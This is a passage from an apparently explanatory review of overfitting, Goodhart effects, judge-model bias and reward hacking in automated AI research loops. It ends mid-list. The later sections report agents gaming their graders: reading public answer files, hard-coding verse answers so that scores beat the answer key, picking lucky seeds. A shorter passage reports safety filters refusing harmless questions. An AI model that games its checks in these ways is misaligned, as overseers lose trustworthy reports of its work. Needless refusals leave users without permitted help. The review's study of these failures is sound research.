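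However, the proof needs impractically large held-out sets. The theorem requires about 67 million examples to cover 700 candidates, about as many as in Karpathy's two-day run, with a budget of ten and answers within 5 points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. Their simulation used much looser ones with a held-out set of 10,000 examples, and the program still reported the worthless classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points.

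Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards:

1. The program stores the best score so far and a step size, such as 1 point.
2. If a new submission beats the best by more than one step, the program publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step, and stores it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the program repeats the old best score and reveals nothing more about the submission.

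A score can rise by a full point at most 100 times between 0 and 100%, so the program almost always gives the same reply as before. Contestants therefore learn too little to tailor many candidates to the hidden labels. Even if they attack the system, the error in the published best score is at most proportional to the cube root of (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*). Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than an error proportional to √(log *k* ÷ *n*).

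This guarantee is also weak for small evaluations. With 500 questions and 100 submissions, the cube root is about 0.28, or 28 points, before any constant factor. The step size is also hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it to one standard error of the paired difference. They call this test a heuristic, since a useless change would pass it about 15% of the time and the program does not correct for repeated testing. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls. Several agents that each receive their own feedback and share notes would create the same problem.

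Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who check only whether their latest work scores well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder, which may explain why overfitting is often mild. Karpathy's loop fits this description only partly, because it requires no minimum improvement and the agent sees the exact score of every failed attempt. A team could set a minimum improvement and hide the exact scores of failed attempts before starting the loop, and neither restriction would need human attention overnight.

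### Less overfitting than feared

Competitions and public benchmarks have provided evidence on these worries for years. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two large studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set, probably because the new photographs were harder. The models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, which wouldn't happen if those models' gains had come from fitting the old test.

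In the other study, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions. During a competition, teams see their scores on one part of the test data, and Kaggle uses another part for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One proposed explanation is that competing models make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions may provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck.

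These results are reassuring about overfitting, but they don't show that the top entry is the best one. Blum and Hardt analysed a Kaggle competition on photo quality with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. They compared the leader of the public ranking with the next nine submissions on 8,400 private test examples. After they corrected for the nine comparisons, only the eighth- and ninth-place submissions differed significantly from the leader. The competition had identified a group of good models, but their order was mostly uncertain.

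Publishing only the best of several scores can mislead even when nobody overfits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. It identified 27 model versions that Meta had tested there privately before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and a company published only the best score, that score would be about two noise units too high. This bias would come purely from choosing which score to publish, since voters ask their own questions and there is no fixed set of answers to fit.

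### Do agents overfit more than people?

Findings about human competitors may not apply to agents. Kaggle limits how often a team can submit, whereas an agent can check its score every few minutes for days and use every digit of it. But agents built on the same model may keep proposing the same familiar techniques, which would limit how much they overfit.

Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents running Claude Opus, using instructions modelled on autoresearch. The agents improved models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, over up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw their scores on a development set but not its examples, and the researchers kept a separate held-out set. Scores on the two sets stayed close for all eight tasks.

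The researchers then ran the agents again with a version of the Ladder that reported only whether each candidate had beaten the best so far. These agents did as well as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on every task. The extra precision was therefore of little use, which suggests that the agents' successful changes were large enough to stand out from the noise.

In a further experiment, one agent summarised a winning recipe in at most 32 tokens, and a new agent tried to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data alone. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 recipes. A summary that short can hold a list of standard techniques but very little information about individual development examples. When the researchers instead gave agents the development examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", the development score exceeded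 the held-out score by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. New agents working from summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. (Many of the original agents had simply trained on the development examples.)

This is good evidence that an ordinary loop need not overfit, but the development sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples each. Bertran and colleagues derive a general formula for classification tasks that bounds the error in a kept model's score. With 5,000 examples, a budget of 50 candidates and at most seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first kept model and 4.7 for the seventh. With the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, the bounds are 18 and 35 points. The agents might still avoid overfitting on so small a set, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

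Other agents have lost a good deal by choosing their final entries on development scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work on MLE-bench, in which agents enter past Kaggle competitions and can win simulated medals. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference is the winner's curse applied to the test score, because the entry with the best test score was probably lucky on the test.

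Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced much of the problem to unreliable measurement. Agents had been reporting their own scores, bugs had inflated some of them, and the data split could change from one candidate to the next. Their system uses one fixed split. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data, and the system uses a hidden 10% to guide the search and another hidden 10% only to choose the final entry. With this split, the agents' average position on the competition leaderboards kept improving with more time, from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. They conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work was caused by noise rather than by agents memorising the data.

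*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) also finds a gap between the entries agents choose and their best ones, especially when little information passes between attempts. It suggests that the gap may depend more on how many validation methods the agents use than on how many entries they make. If so, a fixed evaluator would help more than a limit on submissions, but the experiments had too little statistical power to settle this.

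### Separate evaluators in a hypothesis tree

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a system that builds the separation between development and test evaluation into its loop. A coordinating agent keeps a tree of hypotheses, with broad directions near the root and specific changes at the ends of the branches. It gives each change to another agent, which implements it in a separate copy of the code and may run only the development evaluator. If the development score improves by at least 5%, the coordinator can request a merge. A tool then runs the test evaluator on a fresh copy and accepts the change only if its test score also beats the current best.

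Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two ordinary coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on six research tasks with up to 48 hours for each run. A common measure of overfitting, which *FML-bench* (2026) calls the signed gap, is the improvement on development tasks minus the improvement on test tasks. The largest gap appeared when the agents tried to improve a harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 36 of its tasks for development and 53 for testing:

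| Agent | Development gain | Test gain | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.56 points (2 tasks) | 3.78 points (2 tasks) | 1.78 |
| Claude Code | 16.67 points (6 tasks) | 1.89 points (1 task) | 14.78 |
| Arbor | 13.89 points (5 tasks) | 7.55 points (4 tasks) | 6.34 |

Claude Code had the highest development score and the lowest test score of the three. Jin and colleagues take this as a clear sign of overfitting, but the numbers are small. In one pair of Cline's reruns, a quarter of the tasks changed result between identical runs. At that rate, if each score comes from one run, the gap has a standard error of about 11 points. Jin and colleagues say they average three runs unless they specify otherwise, but every score in this comparison matches a whole number of tasks, as a single run would.

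The gap is also the most extreme of 18, from three agents working on six tasks. The gain was larger in development nine times, larger on the test eight times, and equal once. If overfitting were widespread in these runs, the development gains should have been larger much more often. Even without overfitting, the winner's curse would tend to make development gains larger, so its effect was probably modest in most of the runs.

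One of the six tasks was Karpathy's autoresearch, on which Arbor ran 150 experiments and merged nine changes. The original recipe scored about 1.10, where lower is better. Arbor's final recipe scored 1.029 during the search and averaged 1.028 when the researchers retrained it with two new seeds, so the improvement was much larger than any effect of a lucky seed. The retest does not rule out overfitting to the validation text, because only the seeds were new.

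Stronger evidence against overfitting comes from a task in which the agents improved a harness that searches the web to answer difficult questions. Jin and colleagues tested the harness Arbor had developed, without further changes, on two other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on the first set and from 61% to 69% on the second, although both scores on the second set had margins of error of more than 6 points.

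Each time Arbor's merge rule consults the test evaluator and keeps the better version, the test set becomes a little more like a second development set. The harm should be small if this happens rarely. The best of seven candidates that improve nothing will look about 1.35 standard deviations of noise too good, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. Jin and colleagues say they used the Terminal-Bench test set only once, after the search, though their general procedure consults the test set before every merge.

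A third set that nobody uses until the end would avoid the problem, but it would leave fewer examples for the other two. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had enough labelled data to put a fifth of it in the two hidden sets. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, and a pass rate of 70% on a final set of 30 would have a standard error of more than 8 percentage points.

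## When does a higher score stop meaning a better model?

Retesting a winner and checking it on held-out tasks can show that its score has really risen, but not that the model has become better at what people wanted. Suppose a team wants clear explanations and grades them with a judge model that gives longer answers higher scores. A recipe that doubles the length of every answer will score higher on every rerun and on new questions, even if the explanations are no clearer. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users think it measures, and this score would lack it even with no noise or overfitting.

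A score can miss its purpose in at least five ways:

| Gap | Example in a model meant to explain things | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A quality is missing from the metric | The metric counts correct facts, and nobody checks whether a child can follow | Asking readers |
| The grading is biased | The judge favours long answers | Comparing its choices with people's |
| The tasks are unrepresentative | The questions are about physics, but most users ask about law | Sampling real requests |
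| Other abilities suffer | Explanations improve while arithmetic gets worse | Running evaluations that the loop isn't trying to raise |
| The gain doesn't carry over to full size | A recipe helps a small model and does nothing for a large one | Training a larger model |

A held-out set won't reveal any of these gaps if it uses the same grader and the same kind of question as the development set.

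### The SmolLM2 study

In May 2026, Prolific ran Karpathy's autoresearch on a task where it could compare the loop's metric with people's preferences. Prolific describes the experiment in *When does autoresearch need a human?* and gives the full results in a technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* Prolific recruits paid participants for studies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are worth buying.

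The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, looked for a better way to train SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, an open chat model with 360 million parameters. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 had picked the preferred answers. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had multiplied the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. Before DPO training, neither probability has changed, so the score is 0.500 by definition.

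The loop ran 50 attempts over about eight hours, five of which failed before the agent could act. The default recipe scored 0.464. Experiment 18 scored 0.508, but the agent could not reproduce that result. Its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training on the same metric.

A researcher then opened a new session with the same Claude model, gave it the loop's results, and asked it to review the 50 experiments and propose a recipe worth trying that the loop hadn't explored. Claude suggested using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, and keeping only the pairs in which the preferred answer had clearly outscored the rejected one. This recipe scored 0.628. Claude then doubled the LoRA rank, which sets how many parameters LoRA adds, from 32 to 64, and the score rose to 0.648, by which point the researcher had spent about five minutes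 on the work.

Prolific writes in the technical report that the agent never proposed LoRA on its own, but its article quotes the agent, after the tenth experiment, listing LoRA as something to try. The agent did not return to the idea in the next 40 attempts. Prolific suggests building an automatic reminder into the loop, but did not test whether one would have worked as well as a researcher.

Prolific then retrained the four recipes at full settings, for about an hour each, and asked 305 people to compare the models' answers to 50 everyday prompts. They gave 1,507 ratings, or about 150 for each pair of models. The percentages below leave out ties:

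| Model | Metric | Wins against the untrained model | Wins against the agent's best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 | – | 47.9% |
| Default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| Agent's best recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.628 | 66.4% | 51.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.648 | 59.7% | 46.4% |

### Did people prefer the lower-scoring model?

Prolific claims that, among the top recipes, people preferred the rank-32 one even though the rank-64 one scored higher. Prolific argues that the larger addition let the model copy GPT-4's preferences too closely, so its answers became too long and too structured for human readers.

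The numbers don't support the claim. Without ties, each comparison with the untrained model rests on just over 120 votes. The 6.7-point gap between 66.4% and 59.7% has a standard error of 6.1 points, so it is only 1.1 standard errors. Counting all 150 ratings in each pair as decisive would raise that to just 1.2. When people compared the two recipes directly, 62 votes went to rank 64, 57 went to rank 32, and 31 were ties. The higher-scoring model was ahead, but a five-vote gap is very weak evidence that people preferred it.

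Prolific also combined all ten comparisons in a Bradley-Terry ranking, which gives each model a strength. A model's predicted chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. Rank 32 has a strength of 1.173 and rank 64 has 1.113, so the ranking predicts that people would choose rank 32 about 51% of the time. Even if people's true preference were 52 to 48, Prolific would need about 4,900 decisive votes for an 80% chance of detecting it. In its article, Prolific correctly calls the two recipes statistically indistinguishable in direct comparison. In its technical report, it calls them "statistically separable by humans", although a table in that report labels the comparison "noisy".

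The last column of the table gives more reason to doubt the metric. The researcher's prompt had raised the score from 0.492 to 0.628 and then 0.648, but in direct comparisons the agent's own recipe received 129 votes against 123 for the two LoRA recipes together. The evidence conflicts, because results against the untrained model favour rank 32 over the agent's recipe by 2.3 standard errors. Based on the combined ranking, rank 32 would be expected to win about 53% of the time. The large gain in score may therefore have produced only a small improvement that people could notice.

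Prolific describes the metric as directionally sound because its ranking of the four trained recipes had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ranking. A random ordering of four recipes would do at least that well one time in six.

One likely weakness of the metric is that it measures only the probability the model assigns to existing answers, not the quality of what the model writes. Asked for a haiku about autumn, the rank-64 model produced line after line about "Autumn's autumn leaves", and all three raters preferred the agent's earlier recipe. The evidence that readers disliked GPT-4's style is weaker. Among the comments Prolific grouped by theme, 181 praised detail and 155 praised structure, while 116 praised brevity.

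The metric scores come from the search, but people rated models that Prolific had retrained at larger settings. Some of the disagreement may come from this retraining rather than from any difference in how GPT-4 and people judge quality.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

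In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest proxy score also favors large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are rarely the best players. Repeating the test averages out the luck behind the winner's curse, but not the mismatch between height and skill.

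**Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speed they were designed for. Among ordinary answers, a longer explanation may well be better, but an optimiser can push the length to ten pages, where adding more makes the answer worse.

In the **causal** case, someone raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure. A teacher can raise marks by drilling exam technique or by altering the marks, though the pupils know no more than before. Training a model on the format of a quiz can raise its score in the same way.

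In the **adversarial** case, another party with its own aims responds to the measure. In the standard story, a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits its grader, can also belong here.

Discounting large gains works fairly well for regressional errors, because the optimiser still makes progress, only less than the score suggests. But a discount calculated from ordinary answers doesn't help when the optimiser has moved to answers of a different kind.

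### Rising scores and falling quality

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human votes to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices and then optimised a language model to score highly on the proxies.

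The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model from its starting behaviour with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found

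gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

gold reward = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors in the proxy eat into it. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model to earn more reward. In both cases the proxy score keeps climbing while the gold reward rises, peaks and falls. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

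The fall matters because the simplest regressional model can't produce it. If the proxy equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means higher quality on average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising the proxy depends on how often very large errors occur. Optimisation keeps helping or at worst becomes useless when they are rare, but when they are common enough, the highest scores go mostly to answers with enormous errors, and further optimisation can do harm.

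*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy whose scores are all off by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it does no damage. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A team therefore can't assume that quality will follow the same curve with its next metric as it did with its last.

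*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy fell with no visible early gain. During the training of a legal reasoning model, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger held-out set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

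How far can a team optimise safely? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the limit to the amount of preference data behind the proxy. Their theory gives

largest true gain ≈ σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(*pM*)))

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* passes ln(*pM*), further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks making the model worse.

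Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. The ceiling rises slowly with more data. In the theory's simplest case, where *p* equals 1, using 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' used a model as the gold standard, so neither shows at what point human readers would see the quality fall.

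### How judge models go wrong

Teams often use a judge model where no answer key exists. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

An optimiser searches for whatever raises the score, and bias is often easier to raise than quality.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three well-documented biases in LLM judges. Position bias favours the answer in a certain position, verbosity bias favours the longer answer, and family bias favours answers from the judge's own family of models. Showing each pair in both orders cancels much of the position bias. The other two are harder to remove, and family bias is a particular danger when one company's model both writes and grades the candidates in a loop.

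Judges can also pass work that failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this with the false-pass rate and finds that judges with a generic rubric give too much credit to fluent accounts of unsuccessful work. A team can measure its own judge's false-pass rate on tasks whose real outcome it knows.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a judge on a benchmark of 54 directories. Changing what the rubric asked for made no difference in rounds two to five, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The paper recommends keeping the judge but letting mechanical checks overrule its approval.

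### Calibrating a judge against people

To calibrate a judge, people grade a sample of the answers it has graded. The team then learns a correction from the differences and applies it to the judge's other scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) does this by matching the two sets of scores by percentile. If 90% of the judge's scores are below 8 and 90% of people's are below 6, a judge's 8 becomes a 6. The method needs only a small human-graded sample and doesn't change the judge.

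This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it can't change which answer the judge chooses, because the answer that scored higher before the correction still does. To change the choice, the correction has to depend on more than the score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* corrects the judge's confidence separately within groups. Suppose the judge gives longer answers a 75% chance of being preferred, on average, while people prefer them only 60% of the time. Subtracting 15 percentage points in that group turns a 55% preference for a longer answer into 40%, and the shorter answer wins. The method, CaLLM, applies such corrections across many groups at once. It reduced bias on five sets of human preferences and improved the judge's predictions. The paper proves that naming a known bias, such as length, gives a stronger guarantee than relying on the method to find it.

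The labelled sample has to resemble the answers under test, but those answers change as the loop runs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less. It also cites evidence that judges that reason before grading do better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when another model is trained against them. A team should therefore check its judge on answers from late in the search, because those have been optimised against it the most.

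A team that uses a model as a judge also has to choose the right measure of agreement with the reference scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

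Much of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to have good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 scores, so two-thirds of comparisons were ties. When Landesberg showed it two answers and asked which was better, the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61% on a matched set of 7,000 pairs. But that set included some very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

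Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can still work for comparing whole models across many prompts, which is closer to what a hill-climbing loop does. Over many prompts, even a weak preference on each one can produce a reliable average, including when the preference is for longer answers.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* suggests a limit on how well a judge can agree with people. It draws on 50,769 decisive votes between pairs of models, with data up to June 2026. Predictions of people's choices from the conversations levelled off at about 66% accuracy, and a judge model that read both sides added about one point. Landesberg's judge agreed with the reference on 81% of the pairs where it expressed a preference. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the difficulty of the pairs probably explains part of the gap. Among pairs that Landesberg's judge had first scored as ties,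 its accuracy ranged from 66% when the answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart. This matters late in a loop, when most comparisons are between close candidates.

Human votes have biases too. In the HUMAINE data, longer answers did not win more often, but flattering answers won slightly more often even after Prolific adjusted for each model's strength. A judge calibrated perfectly to these votes would also reward some flattery.

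### A 97% average and an 86% floor

A benchmark may have a sound answer key and unbiased grading, yet its score may still leave out something users need. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

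The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The calculation is strict. If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is

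C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. This gives 1 for six right answers, but only 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score.

If errors were spread at random, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models do better because their errors are concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, was right on a single try 97.8% of the time and on all four of four tries 97.5% of the time. Its result on a given question rarely changes between tries. It usually solves every variant in a family or repeatedly gets one of them wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

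An average can make two models look more alike than users would find them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The family score has wider margins of error, which usually makes a score worse for hill-climbing, but here the gap grew faster than the margins did. A hill-climbing loop could therefore use the stricter family score and still distinguish these two models.

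The results don't show how often models fail at everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the test concentrates on known weak spots. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' averages, but nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

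The mix of tasks can also hide uneven gains. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A team that tested only text would greatly overestimate the benefit to someone who sends photographs.

Some of the failures were refusals. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at these harmless questions, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A loop that rewarded only refusing dangerous requests could cause more of these refusals, and its metric would not show them. The team would need a second evaluation made up of harmless requests, and a limit on how far the score on it may fall.

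### From small models to large ones

A change can also improve a small model's score without improving the large model that people will use. The gains from Karpathy's two-day run did carry over, but only to a model twice as deep that ran on the same code.

Gao and colleagues provide some evidence about larger jumps. They optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one gained less true quality. It started from a higher level, so it may have had less to learn from a small and imperfect reward model. True quality peaked after both models had moved about the same distance from their starting behaviour, and both exploited the reward model's errors to about the same extent. In this case, developers could have used the small model to judge when to stop optimising the large one, but not to reliably estimate how much the large one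 would gain.

Rankings can also change with model size. In Heineman and colleagues' study, choosing between training texts by small models' results gave the wrong choice in about one comparison in six, even with bits per byte as the metric. If a difference depends on size, repeating the small experiment won't correct the error. Karpathy's rule for nanochat, that a change must work at every model size, guards against this, but each extra size requires another training run before a change can be accepted.

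## When does an agent exploit the grading instead of improving the system?

A flawed metric can mislead a loop even when the agent follows every instruction. An agent can also raise the score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking may look the same as ordinary overfitting on a chart of scores. A larger development set reduces overfitting, but it doesn't stop reward hacking, because an agent that can copy the answers to 500 tasks can copy the answers to 5,000.

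### Overfitting or reward hacking?

An agent that tries 300 learning rates and keeps the one that scores best may overfit, but it isn't cheating. If it instead writes the answers to the development tasks into its code, it is reward hacking. Some cases fall in between. The agent in Karpathy's loop was following its instructions when it replaced one random seed with another, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists picking favourable seeds among the hacks observed.

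Li and colleagues define hacking by how the agent obtained its score, so the score alone can't reveal it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, says in the *Background* to its findings on cheating that a measurement loses validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. A team can therefore throw out a score without proving bad faith, but it still needs to know what happened before it can fix the loop.

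The first sign that an agent is exploiting the grading is usually a large gap between its public score and a hidden one. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave two agents census data to classify, with the answers to the public test in a file the agents could open. All ten runs reached 100% on the 200 public examples and averaged about 81% on 200 hidden ones. An ordinary method would not get every public example right and about a fifth of the hidden ones wrong.

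A small mismatch between the reported score and a trusted calculation is much weaker evidence of exploitation. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran 240 control episodes in which the agent changed nothing, and the two still differed in 11 of them. They call such a mismatch inconclusive without direct evidence, such as an edit to the grader or a log showing that the training program read test data.

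An agent's written reasoning can also help, but it is easy to read too much into it. For *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in prediction tasks and found that six of seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that counted as hacking. But one of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1%. It may have noticed the shortcut without regarding it as cheating.

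Experts can also disagree about a change when they have all the evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model to a fixed loss. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting, so they were only noise. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, but some of their changes were fitted too closely to the target loss. One change froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. METR considers this a special case of reward hacking, while the maintainer of the public contest behind the task thinks late freezing is a reasonable technique that the agent had tuned too tightly. The maintainer would accept about 70% of the two agents' ideas, and those ideas account for 50% to 60% of the speed-up. Retesting exposed the noise, but judging the remaining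 changes took someone who knew the field.

### Two agents and 258 recitations

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking in a real project that wasn't designed to provoke it. Their app helps people memorise the Quran. From an error-filled automatic transcript, it has to identify which verses the person recited, divide the words between those verses, and reject recordings that aren't recitation. They had 258 recordings from users, four of which were not recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for the three tasks, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

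Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts, starting from the same empty program. They used a loop modelled on Karpathy's, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. Neither agent could edit the scoring program. But the first study had no held-out set, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers for every recording the agent's program got wrong.

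All six runs arrived at the same general method, which standardises the spelling, uses short runs of words to find the right chapter, and then aligns the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044. Claude's three runs had stopped by then, with scores between 0.062 and 0.088, after the agent declined to write special cases for single recordings. Codex kept going and wrote special cases for its remaining failures. Its final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 stored verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched the garbled transcript of a single recording directly to its verse.

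Codex averaged 0.007 (lower is better), about ten times better than Claude's 0.078. Two of Codex's runs beat the answer key, which scored 0.008 because two of the key's entries were inconsistent. A score better than the answer key's is a good reason to read the code. Codex hadn't broken any rule, though, because the instructions didn't mention storing answers.

Askarbekuly and colleagues changed the setup for the second study by holding out 107 recordings, telling both agents about this held-out set, removing the correct answers from the failure reports, and isolating each run from the others.

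| Average of three runs (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, score on all recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study, stored answers per run | 0 | 19 to 41 |
| Second study, score on the development set | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, stored answers per run | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out score for finding and splitting verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Held-out score including rejections | 0.121 | 0.251 |

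The memorising stopped, and Codex's general method transferred better than Claude's, at 0.085 against 0.121. This surprised Askarbekuly and colleagues, who had expected from the first study that Codex's work would not transfer. The evidence is thin, with only three runs for each agent. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, and the two agents' best runs were nearly equal, at 0.079 and 0.080. Still, an agent that memorises answers under one set-up can do good general work under another.

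The order reverses on the full score because one Codex program accepted a recording that wasn't recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so that mistake added 0.5. Codex's gap between development and held-out scores was 4.5 times Claude's, as Askarbekuly and colleagues had predicted, but the same mistake explains most of the difference. Without it, the gaps are about 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude.

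The app now uses the best agent-built program, which scored 0.079 on the held-out set (lower is better), compared with 0.760 for the pipeline people built by hand over several months. One missed rejection accounts for 0.5 of the older pipeline's score, so the new program is about three times better at finding and splitting verses, rather than the ten times that the total scores suggest. Askarbekuly and colleagues also chose the program by its held-out score, so that score may be slightly better because of luck.

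Four conditions changed together, so nobody can tell which one ended the memorising. Hiding the correct answers left the agents with less to memorise, and the held-out set made memorising pointless, so telling the agents about the test may have done little. Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only whether the agents are told about it.

They draw five design rules from what went wrong:

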